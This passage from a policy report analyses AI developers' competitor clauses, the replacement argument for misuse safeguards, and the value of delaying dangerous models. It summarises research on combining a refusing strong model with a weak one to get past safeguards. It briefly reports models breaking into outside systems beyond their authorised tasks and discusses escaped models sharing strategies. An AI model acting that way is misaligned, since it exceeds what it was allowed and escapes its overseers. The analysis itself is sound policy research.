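of the harm. Someone who counted every misuser equally would have put the figure at 70%. A safeguard can stop most of the people who try to misuse a model and still leave most of the harm.

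The simple formula also overstates the benefit of safeguards because it assumes that A's safeguard never fails. If the safeguard stops only a share b of misusers, it prevents b × (1 − s·v) of the harm. Also, v can exceed 1, because a person whom A refuses may find a model better suited to the attack. The refusal then makes matters worse. This is probably uncommon, since someone who knew of a better model would usually have started with it.

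The formula also takes B's lack of a safeguard as given. Suppose that s and v are both 1, but that B's developer could add the same safeguard. Safeguarding only one model would prevent none of the harm, but safeguarding both would prevent all of it. Each developer can therefore truthfully claim that its own safeguard would achieve nothing while the other model lacks one. A standard that binds both developers solves this problem. But if B's weights are already public, nobody can add a safeguard to the existing copies, so the solution works only for later models.

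### When lowering a safeguard would change nothing

Some companies' frameworks allow them to relax safeguards when a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that would have to hold for this not to change the risk of misuse, assuming the two models are equally capable. Misusers would have to know about the competitor's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain no extra benefit from using both models together. Williams and colleagues call the first two conditions "questionable" and think the third is unlikely to hold. They don't claim that the list is complete.

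A terrorist may not know which model would help him most. He might choose a famous model over a more capable one, and if the famous model's developer has relaxed its safeguards, he may succeed where he would otherwise have failed. Such ignorance offers little reassurance about cyber attacks in 2026, since hackers were discussing GLM-5.2 on their forums soon after it appeared. Attackers are less certain to know which model would help most when developers keep the results of dangerous-capability tests private.

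Switching to a model that lacks a safeguard is harder for some people than for others. Running an open model on someone else's servers costs little, but a person who wants privacy has to find suitable machines and set the model up. Many people already use a popular closed model, and if its developer relaxes the safeguards, they don't have to switch.

A developer that wants to rely on these conditions must also judge its competitor's model correctly. This is difficult even with full access to a model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter protections although it had not yet established whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold. An outsider must rely on press releases and published test results, which may exaggerate what a model can do. Companies also keep some safeguards confidential, so a well-protected model can look poorly protected. Williams and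 colleagues worry that competitive pressure will encourage these mistakes, because a company that makes them saves time and money.

### Using two models together

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, studied what a misuser gains from combining models. Many harmful tasks have a difficult part that is harmless in itself and an easy part that is plainly malicious. A strong model with good safeguards will do the difficult part and a weak model without them will do the malicious part, so the misuser can complete the task without any safeguard failing.

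In the main experiment, the researchers used two models to produce working programs that contained a deliberate security flaw. There were 300 tasks, made from 100 programming questions with three possible flaws each. Claude 3 Opus, the stronger model, wrote a secure program, and Llama 2 70B, the weaker one, then altered it to add the flaw. GPT-4 judged whether the result worked and contained the flaw. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, because it refused, and Llama 2 70B succeeded about 3% of the time at best, because it lacked the skill. Together they succeeded 43% of the time. Having a single model do both steps improved results far less.

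That pair showed the largest jump. Another weak model, Mixtral 8x7B, already scored 25% alone and 31% with Claude 3 Opus. In a separate test on 130 hacking tasks, Mixtral rose from 11% alone to 22% with Claude 3 Opus.

These models are old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. An AI model wrote the tasks and another graded the answers. Jones and colleagues also did not thoroughly try to get past the strong models' safeguards directly, which might have worked better. They found that combinations generally became more successful as either model improved, and later work is consistent with this. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5 scored 1.3% on 50 multiple-choice biology questions when asked directly and about 51% in combination with a weak open model, though guessing also earns points on such a test. In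 *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) report that training an open model on a safeguarded model's harmless answers closed about 40% of the gap to an unrestricted leading model in one area of chemistry.

Williams and colleagues cite the 2024 experiments as a reason not to relax safeguards, but most of those experiments combined a model that refused with one that didn't. When a company relaxes its safeguards to match a competitor's, neither model refuses. The closest evidence comes from Claude 3 Haiku, which complied with some of the hacking requests. Haiku and Mixtral each reached about 11% alone and 18% together, a difference not much larger than the margins of error. Two willing models with different strengths could still plausibly do more harm together than either would alone, but the 2024 results don't establish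 how much more.

They show more clearly that an attacker refused by a strong model can still use it for the innocent parts of the job. In the formula, v must then measure how well B does with A's help, which may be far better than B does alone. This strengthens the replacement argument against safeguards that examine one request at a time, but less so against vetting, which can keep an attacker from using the strong model at all. Brown and colleagues also found promise in monitoring a user's requests together over time.

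### Accidents and models that act unasked

People who get dangerous medical advice from a chatbot didn't choose the chatbot to get that advice. If one company makes its advice safer, its customers benefit even if a competitor's customers don't. The formula still works, but s is close to zero because hardly anyone leaves a product to get worse advice. Williams and colleagues therefore expect accidents to increase with the number of people who use careless companies' models, so a second careless company adds new victims.

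The same is true when a model does harm on its own initiative. No attacker is choosing between suppliers, and one company's failure doesn't use up the danger from another's. If each of n careless developers independently has a chance p of a serious loss of control, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1%, the total probability is 1% for one developer, just under 2% for two and 9.6% for ten. Williams and colleagues also use 1% to argue that a second risky model could double the probability. They add that several escaped models might exchange code or strategies, which would make the combined danger greater than the sum of their separate dangers.

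Real developers' failures aren't independent. Companies train their models in similar ways, so one undiscovered flaw might affect all of them, and if that flaw didn't exist, all of them would be safe. The second developer then adds less than its full 1% to the total risk. But more developers also mean more competition, which could lead each to take more risks.

By late 2026, OpenAI models had broken into part of a code repository, and Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had entered three outside organisations' systems during badly configured tests. The OpenAI incident did not make those three organisations any better off. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Cyber went outside its authorised task far less often than its predecessor had. If that improvement from better training carries over to real use, it would be worth having even if no other company's models improved.

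### If one failure would be decisive

A second model without the safeguard adds less harm when the first model's failure would already be as bad as possible. Some researchers fear that a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people, could kill everyone, in which case a second one could cause no further deaths.

Suppose that three developers each have an 80% chance of building one, and that each has only a 10% chance of making it safe. Whichever developer succeeds first decides the outcome, because a safe superintelligence would prevent dangerous ones from appearing later. All of these numbers are invented. The chance of catastrophe is then the chance that anyone builds the system, multiplied by the 90% chance that it is unsafe:

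| Developers | Calculation | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| One | (1 − 0.2) × 0.9 | 72% |
| Two | (1 − 0.2²) × 0.9 | 86.4% |
| Three | (1 − 0.2³) × 0.9 | 89.28% |

The third developer would pose a 72% risk if it were alone. Because it raises the total by less than 3 percentage points, it can argue that its withdrawal would make little difference. But an additional chance of almost 3% that everyone dies is still enormous, and if all three developers withdrew, the entire 89.28% risk would disappear.

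The calculation also covers only whether the third developer takes part, but a safeguard changes how likely its system is to be safe. Suppose the third developer has a 90% chance of making its system safe while the other two stay at 10%. Each is equally likely to be first, so the average chance that the first system is unsafe falls from 90% to about 63%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 62.8%. On these assumptions, the careful third developer makes the world considerably safer than it would be with only the two careless ones. The benefit would be smaller if the extra care made the third developer less likely to finish first. And if a safe superintelligence could not prevent later dangerous ones, every careless developer would again add substantially to the risk.

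### Is it wrong to do what someone else would do anyway?

The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed this in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that the world would be better if nobody did this work, but says someone equally capable will take the job if he doesn't.

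Glover separated this excuse from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. To answer that claim, he imagined a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch. The following week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every villager's bowl. No bandit now takes enough from anyone to be noticed, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that a tiny share of a harm should still count as a share. The same reasoning applies to a series of releases that each add a little risk, but not to the weapons scientist's claim that his refusal would prevent no harm at all.

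Bernard Williams described a harder version of the scientist's choice in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist with a family to support, can't find work. An older colleague offers him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research more zealously. If only results matter, George should accept. Williams thought this was wrong, because people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do, and because judging by results alone would require George to treat his deepest commitments as just one more item in a calculation.

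An AI company that believes its own technology is dangerous can defend building it with the older colleague's argument that a less careful company might otherwise take its place. Bernard Williams's reply gives the company, or an engineer who works there, a reason to refuse to help an attacker even when the attacker will get the same help elsewhere. That reason is weaker support for a law, because a refusal that changes nothing may keep the engineer's conscience clear but doesn't make the people the law is meant to protect any safer.

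## What do the rules say when a competitor crosses the line first?

Several AI companies have written a version of the replacement argument into their safety frameworks through competitor clauses, which let a developer change its safeguards according to what other developers do. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with published frameworks in October 2025 and found stated or implied comparisons with rivals' models at six: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

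Under Meta's clause, a rival's release might mean that a dangerous Meta model never counts as having reached the threshold. Under OpenAI's, the threshold stays the same but the safeguards may become weaker. Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised to delay dangerous models only in certain competitive situations, so whether the promise applies depends partly on what its rivals do.

### OpenAI's conditions

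OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the most detailed clause of the six. OpenAI added it in April 2025, and its first framework, from 2023, had nothing similar. The clause applies when another developer builds or releases a model with "High" or "Critical" ability and doesn't add comparable safeguards. A model reaches High, the lower threshold, if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

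OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done. It may then lower the safeguards it requires in the same field, such as cybersecurity, only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are stricter.

These are demanding conditions, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them. The clause gives no figure for a "meaningful" increase. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends, the company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Rivals can also influence OpenAI without the clause, because the group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether a new model's safeguards are good enough. The duty to stay stricter than the rival doesn't apply to that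 judgement, so a rival's model could change the outcome of a close decision without OpenAI formally lowering any requirement.

The open-weight model GLM-5.3 is a useful test of the clause. OpenAI counts a model as High in cybersecurity if, among other things, it automates the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. GLM-5.3 could build Firefox exploits and its safeguards were easy to get past, so OpenAI could plausibly have argued in autumn 2026 that a rival had crossed that threshold without comparable safeguards.

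OpenAI would still have had to show that relaxing its own safeguards added little risk. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, it could have pointed out that skilled attackers already had GLM-5.3. But many less skilled people use OpenAI's products and would never set up a downloaded model. The argument would have been much weaker for Astra, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* calls the company's first Critical model, because attackers would probably have gained abilities that GLM-5.3 lacked. The clause doesn't clearly separate these cases, because it lets OpenAI adjust safeguards across a whole "capability area". A rival's High model could therefore let OpenAI reconsider safeguards on a Critical one, subject only to the condition about overall risk.

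The clause may not last in its current form. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI is rewriting the whole framework because its models are approaching or crossing the thresholds it originally set. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* dates the announcement to 18 August 2026. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical two weeks later, it still referred readers to the April 2025 framework.

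### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025. The later version still acknowledges that some safeguards are of limited value unless the whole industry uses them. That acknowledgement doesn't permit the company to drop any safeguards, but a separate passage lets it adjust its protection of a model's weights if publicly available models have similar abilities and weaker security.

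Meta's threshold depends partly on what other companies' models can do. Under its framework of February 2025, a model reaches the "critical" level only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Suppose Meta and a rival each have a model that could guide a terrorist through making the same weapon. Meta's model wouldn't be critical, because the terrorist could use the rival's instead. If the rival applied the same test, neither company would have to treat its model as critical, even though both models are dangerous. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice, and Meta might avoid this result by ignoring rival models that have good safeguards.

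Williams and colleagues illustrate this problem with a legal example in which a worker breathed asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two of them would have caused his cancer. Each mine owner can show that he would have fallen ill without the exposure at its mine, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable. An AI company that recognised a risk, added safeguards and later weakened them to match a competitor might do especially badly in court, because it would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

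Amazon asks whether a model helps more than publicly available research and existing tools. Its example is internet search, so it is unclear whether the comparison includes other AI models. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to currently available tools, including open-weight models. Each time anyone publishes a stronger open-weight model, Microsoft's next model therefore adds less by comparison, even if it is more dangerous than the one before. OpenAI avoided this in its biology threshold by comparing models with the tools available in 2021.

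### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy mentioned rivals only in the case of an "extreme emergency". If a reckless developer seemed likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe that AI could help to stop, Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions after consulting governments. It would have done so to fight the danger, not to keep up with a competitor.

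In October 2024 Anthropic broadened this considerably. It might now lower its own safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Its reason was that it would add only a small amount of risk. In return it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and to press the US government to regulate. The clause was in a footnote. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that many people took the main text as a firm promise to pause if safeguards weren't ready, and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

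Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to maintain its existing protections against people with basic scientific training who want to make chemical or biological weapons. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing the weights is now among its recommendations for the industry.

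Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026) contains two promises to delay, and both depend on its competitors. The first applies if Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, but the promise lapses if it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. The second applies if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

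Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is clearly better and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost. This promise doesn't necessarily involve delay, and it means a competitor's actions can lead Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards.

The promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines narrowly. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. Being able to help a terrorist make a biological weapon, or to break into computer networks, isn't enough to qualify, and the policy has no separate threshold for cyber attacks. Neither promise would therefore have applied to Mythos Preview merely because of its skill at writing exploits.

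Even for highly capable models, Appendix A omits the situation that worries Anthropic most. Suppose three companies are a few months apart and one of them has poor safeguards. Anthropic hasn't promised to delay in that case, because it isn't clearly ahead and its competitors aren't all safe. But it writes that it would strongly consider pausing in cases its promises don't cover.

The rewrite also changed what happens when Anthropic doesn't know enough about its rivals. Williams and Freund explain that the old policy started from strict safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if competitors were lax, while the new one starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. A lack of evidence about a rival used to be a reason to keep the strict safeguards, but under Appendix A it can mean that no promise applies. Anthropic expects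 to lack enough information in many cases.

One threshold in version 3.4, for novel chemical and biological weapons, still doesn't take competitors into account. It concerns models that could replace a rare kind of specialist, of whom there might be only hundreds in the world. To decide whether a team would otherwise need such a specialist, Anthropic imagines a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A dangerous model released by a rival in 2026 therefore can't make Anthropic's next model look harmless.

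| Policy | Trigger | What it permits | What it demands in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A reckless developer is about to cause a catastrophe | Looser restrictions, where AI helps to stop it | Consultation with governments |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival passes or nears a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Lower safeguards | Acknowledgement of the overall risk, and lobbying for regulation |
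| Anthropic, July 2026 | Anthropic has no clear lead, and rivals are not demonstrably safe | Going ahead without the promised delay | An analysis of rivals, if Anthropic relies on the comparison when total risk is high |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival's model is High or Critical and lacks comparable safeguards | Lower safeguards in the same field | Public notice, stricter safeguards than the rival's, no meaningful rise in overall risk |
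| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Similar public models have weaker security | Weaker protection of the weights | Nothing in the clause |
| Meta, February 2025 | The catastrophe could happen without Meta's model | Treating the model as below the critical threshold | Nothing in the clause |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Current tools already offer similar help | Counting only the model's added help | Nothing in the clause |
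| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research or existing tools already offer similar help | Counting only the model's added help | Nothing in the clause |

### Was Anthropic right to rewrite its policy?

Anthropic mainly argues that one company can't keep the total danger from AI low by itself, because that danger depends on several companies. If a careful developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one falls behind and loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models or to influence policy. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

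Anthropic (2026) also argued from experience in its announcement of version 3. It said the old policy had partly succeeded, because the need to comply had pushed its staff to build better filters against questions about weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. But the company had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, and it was disappointed. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that they were safe, but the tests didn't prove them dangerous either. It supported a longer study in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

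Some of the later safeguards might also have been impossible for one company to provide. The research organisation RAND has described a level of security that would stop the world's most capable cyber powers from stealing a model. RAND considers this level "currently not possible" and expects companies would need help from national security agencies to achieve it. Anthropic could have redefined its future requirements to make them easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

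Holden Karnofsky, whose 2024 primer explained if-then commitments, led the rewrite. According to Williams and Freund, he calls the move away from an implied promise to pause the biggest change in version 3, and he thinks sufficient regulation is unlikely. They also write that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have forced the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work.

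Williams and Freund, who work at GovAI and helped write the 2025 brief that criticised competitor clauses, disliked version 3 at first but came to view it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could honour its promise by pausing, and so fall behind. It could leave the promise in place and use the escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to understate the risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its risks. They prefer the last option because they think a promise a company won't keep is worse than an honest statement of what it will do. They also note that Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard it already had.

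Critics still have substantial objections. A company that promises to pause and then doesn't will face public anger and perhaps regulation. It is unlikely to face the same reaction if it publishes a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead. A pause would also have been strong evidence that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have led governments to act. Other companies may copy the weaker promises without copying the new reports. If only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should press harder for regulation than it does. It could also have made more promises that don't depend on anyone else, such as keeping a minimum number of staff on its safety goals or getting the board's approval before releasing especially capable models.

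The collective-action argument seems strong against an open-ended pause, which could make a company lose its place among the leaders, but it is weaker against a short one. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed some training. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment. He called this delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

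Amodei presented the six-week delay as voluntary, and Anthropic took it without a commanding lead. Anthropic could therefore have promised a delay of that length in advance, whatever its competitors did. But the old policy could have required it to wait until the safeguards were ready, however long that took, and a voluntary delay of six weeks is poor evidence that any company would have done that.

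### Comparison under the European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI separates safety measures, which make a model behave less dangerously or make it harder to misuse, from security measures, which protect it from theft and unauthorised access. Williams and colleagues read the section on security, Commitment 6, as allowing comparison with open-weight models. They find it less clear whether a company may make such comparisons when choosing safety measures, and the EU's AI Act does not settle the matter.

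There is a sensible reason to treat protection against theft differently from safety measures. Someone able to steal a closely guarded model can certainly download a public one. If the public model is at least as capable, almost every thief would switch to it, and it would serve them as well, so strong protection of the closed model prevents little harm. Safety measures still help because they also protect people from bad advice, accidents and misusers who wouldn't bother to switch.

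The comparison still has to cover the right abilities. A developer that relied only on GLM-5.3's strong results with Chrome exploits might weaken the safeguards on a model that was much better at the rest of an attack. The reasoning also doesn't extend to a competitor's closed model, because its owner could improve its safeguards at any time.

### One careless company can set the floor

Williams and colleagues describe how competitor clauses could erode safety standards. In a race to the bottom, one company releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, and the others lower theirs to avoid losing business. Because many companies use the same trigger, standards could fall suddenly.

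Suppose that four companies have equally capable models and that equal numbers of people try to misuse each one. At first, every company's safeguards stop 90% of attempts. One company then weakens its safeguards so that they stop only 20%. If nobody switches models, the share of attempts that succeed is

(10% + 10% + 10% + 80%) / 4 = 27.5%

The other three now lower their safeguards until they stop 21%, which is still stricter than the careless company. The share that succeed becomes

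(79% + 79% + 79% + 80%) / 4 = 79.25%

But if everyone who wants to misuse a model switches to the weakest one, 80% of attempts succeed both before and after the other companies lower their safeguards. The damage a competitor clause does therefore depends mainly on how many misusers switch, which nobody has measured well. In this example, OpenAI's promise to stay stricter would also achieve little on its own. The company's separate condition about overall risk would forbid the fall to 21% if few people switched, provided OpenAI estimated switching correctly.

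Whether standards recover depends on what the careless company does next. If it strengthens its safeguards, OpenAI's clause would require OpenAI to stay stricter and so to strengthen its own. But a company that has published its model's weights can't strengthen the safeguards on copies people already have, so the reason for lowering standards remains.

Companies don't have to lower their standards because a careless competitor has. A reputation for safety can attract customers, business partners and skilled staff, and a company that already has strong safeguards may find new regulations easier to meet. But defenders of competitor clauses can argue that a company without one will probably abandon its framework if the alternative is bankruptcy, whereas OpenAI's clause at least sets conditions for partly relaxing its requirements.

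### Small steps can add up

Standards could also erode even if no company is careless, as the small increases in risk described in the previous section compound. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic.

Suppose that ten companies each make one change a month to their models or safeguards, and that each change adds 1% to the prevailing risk. There are 120 changes in a year, so the risk multiplies by

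1.01^120 ≈ 3.3

If each change instead added 1% of the risk at the start of the year, the risk after a year would be 1 + 120 × 0.01 = 2.2 times its original level. Compounding gives a higher figure because each company uses the latest level of risk as its baseline. After two years of compounding, the risk would be almost eleven times its original level.

No single company could have prevented much of this. If one of the ten made no changes all year, the risk would still multiply by 1.01^108, or about 2.9. Each company could also say that none of its changes was meaningful, since nobody can measure a 1% change in the risk of a catastrophe.

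The 1% figure is invented, and real releases don't all push risk in the same direction. A model that finds vulnerabilities can help defenders repair them, and a new model that is no better than a public one may add almost no risk. But ten companies could follow their frameworks exactly and still produce the threefold increase if, under those frameworks, they compare themselves only with one another.

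### Which remedies would work?

A fixed baseline addresses gradual erosion most directly. Suppose all ten companies measured risk against the level on 1 January and agreed to stop if it rose by half. The 41st change would cross that line, at the beginning of May. This would be a clear warning that the total was too high, but the company that made the change would have added no more than any of the other nine, and it could fairly ask why it should be the one to stop. Somebody would still have to decide who cuts back.

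Fixed baselines also protect only the part of a framework that uses them. OpenAI compares biological risk with the tools of 2021 when it decides whether a model is High, but its competitor clause lets it lower the safeguards that follow from that decision. Anthropic's comparison with 2023 keeps the weapons threshold in place, but the strongest safeguards at that threshold are recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic promises only protections at least as strong as its existing ones. It will also get harder to test how much a new model helps compared with older tools, because researchers need people who don't use newer ones, and there will be fewer of them.

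Under version 3.4, Anthropic publishes a report on its risks every three to six months. If it thinks the industry's total risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with rivals, it must explain in the report how their models and safeguards compare with its own and how this affected the decision. It must also describe the benefits and what it has done to encourage regulation. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total. Such reports could expose a gradual erosion of safeguards, but only if someone adds up the figures from different companies. They could also speed up a race to the bottom, because when one company announces that it has lowered its safeguards, the others have a reason to do the same.

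Outsiders can also tell more easily that a company has used its clause if the company must announce it. OpenAI must, and its statements of August and September 2026 describe stricter safeguards rather than weaker ones. Anthropic never needed its old clause to avoid its promise to pause, because it rewrote the policy first. Google DeepMind could use its passage on security without announcing it, and if Meta judged a model not to be "uniquely enabling", outsiders would never see it classified as critical.

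Outside review could catch a company that misjudges its rivals or its own safeguards, but Anthropic's rules for it are limited. If comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the risk report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Neither is an outside reviewer in the ordinary sense. Anthropic must consult an outside reviewer only if the public version of a report on a highly capable model omits important information, or if the Trust asks for it. Williams and Freund complain that the company will otherwise be "grading its own homework". The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, which should help. But a reviewer who sees everything at Anthropic still doesn't know how good OpenAI's confidential safeguards are, and a competitor clause depends on comparing the two companies'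 safeguards.

If the same outside evaluators worked at every leading company, they could check one company's claim that a rival's safeguards were weaker without either company revealing its methods to the other. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that the principles Amodei proposed for legislation in November include giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.

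Both companies also favour common rules, which would remove much of the need for competitor clauses. Anthropic recommends that outside bodies decide which developers must argue for the safety of their models, and judge those arguments. On 30 November, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, so that careful companies wouldn't suffer commercially. Common rules could also make some safeguards cheaper, because under Anthropic's recommendations, developers that follow a credible common regime would need to protect their weights only from those outside it, not from one another. A regime that covered only American companies would exclude Z.ai, whose next open-weight model could give every company inside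 the regime a new reason to ask for looser rules.

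## What has holding back a model achieved after it crossed a threshold?

A standard that only delays a dangerous capability can still prevent harm if defenders use the delay. Suppose OpenAI withholds a dangerous model and Z.ai publishes an equally capable one five months later. Hospitals, banks and software companies have had five months to repair the flaws that attackers would have used. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both limited access to models with strong cyber abilities. The defenders who got access found flaws much faster than they and others could fix them.

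### The adaptation buffer

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls such a delay an adaptation buffer. During this limited period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, but most attackers can't do it yet. She proposed using these buffers well instead of trying to contain dangerous models indefinitely, which she thinks would fail.

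Any given AI capability gets cheaper to achieve over time, so a rule that restricts it has to cover more people every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until the traces in the soil of a large plot of land were enough. In that world, inspectors would have to watch more and more people and would still become less effective.

Developers and governments can lengthen a buffer by delaying the date when an ability becomes widely available, or by recognising earlier that it is coming. A capability threshold can help people recognise it earlier even if it restricts nobody, because a company that announces it has crossed one tells everyone else what to prepare for. Toner warns that the buffer may still be too short, especially if AI advances very quickly or someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation better at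 hacking. She is also much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes what defenders can do with the time gained by holding back a model. It divides the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes initial harm, and wider damage follows. Most AI safety rules target the first two steps. Defenders adapt by intervening in the last three, taking as given which capabilities exist and who has them.

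In their example, a criminal uses a model to write emails that trick a company's staff into revealing secret files. The company can make this harder to attempt by hiding staff contact details, and the state can threaten punishment. The company can defend against the emails by training staff to spot them and giving few of them access to the files. If the criminal gets in anyway, false documents planted among the real ones reduce the value of what he steals. These measures work whichever model he used, so the replacement objection doesn't apply to them.

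### What five months are worth

A simple calculation shows how much the value of a delay depends on the speed of repairs. Suppose that a fix exists and that half of the remaining vulnerable systems receive it every h months. After a delay of L months, the share still exposed is

2^(−L/h)

About five months passed between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights. If half of the remaining systems are patched every two months, a five-month delay leaves about 18% exposed. If patching half takes eight months, the same delay leaves about 65% exposed.

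| Time to patch half the remaining systems | Exposed after 5 months | After 6 months | After 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 2 months | 18% | 13% | 3% |
| 4 months | 42% | 35% | 18% |
| 8 months | 65% | 59% | 42% |

Exposure depends only on the ratio of L to h, so halving the patching time reduces it exactly as much as doubling the delay. With the slowest patching in the table, an extra month of delay reduces exposure from 65% to 59%. Patching twice as fast instead would reduce it to 42%, without any developer having to withhold a model for longer.

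The calculation starts when a fix becomes available, but defenders first have to find the flaw, report it and write the fix. If this takes d months, the share still exposed is 2^(−(L−d)/h). If d is three months, the 18% rises to 50% and the 65% to 84%. Assuming steady halving is also optimistic, because the last systems to receive a fix tend to be ones nobody maintains. And the formula counts every system equally, although one hospital may matter more than a thousand home computers.

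### From "High" to Mythos

OpenAI first treated one of its models as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative* (2026) dates the announcement to 5 February and describes an accompanying pilot scheme that offered trusted access for security work. OpenAI still released the model, with additional safeguards that it says it has strengthened with every launch since. It is hard to say how much the threshold contributed, because a company that sells to large businesses would probably have added some protection against hackers anyway.

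Anthropic imposed a much stricter limit on 7 April. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, because it was concerned that the model could make large-scale attacks more likely that year. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

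No threshold seems to have required Anthropic to restrict Claude Mythos to security researchers. Even the July version of its safety framework had no separate threshold for cyber attacks, so the decision is better evidence of what a worried company may do voluntarily than of what a standard can make it do. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, supported the decision on the day it was announced. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

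If Anthropic had instead sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April, attackers who got past its safeguards could have used it immediately. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), acknowledged that no company, including Anthropic, yet had safeguards strong enough for such a release. The restriction probably kept Mythos's skill at writing exploits from many attackers for up to five months, until GLM-5.3 came close to matching it on Chrome. The delay was probably shorter for finding flaws, because the company Aisle had already reproduced those results with a smaller model and better software around it.

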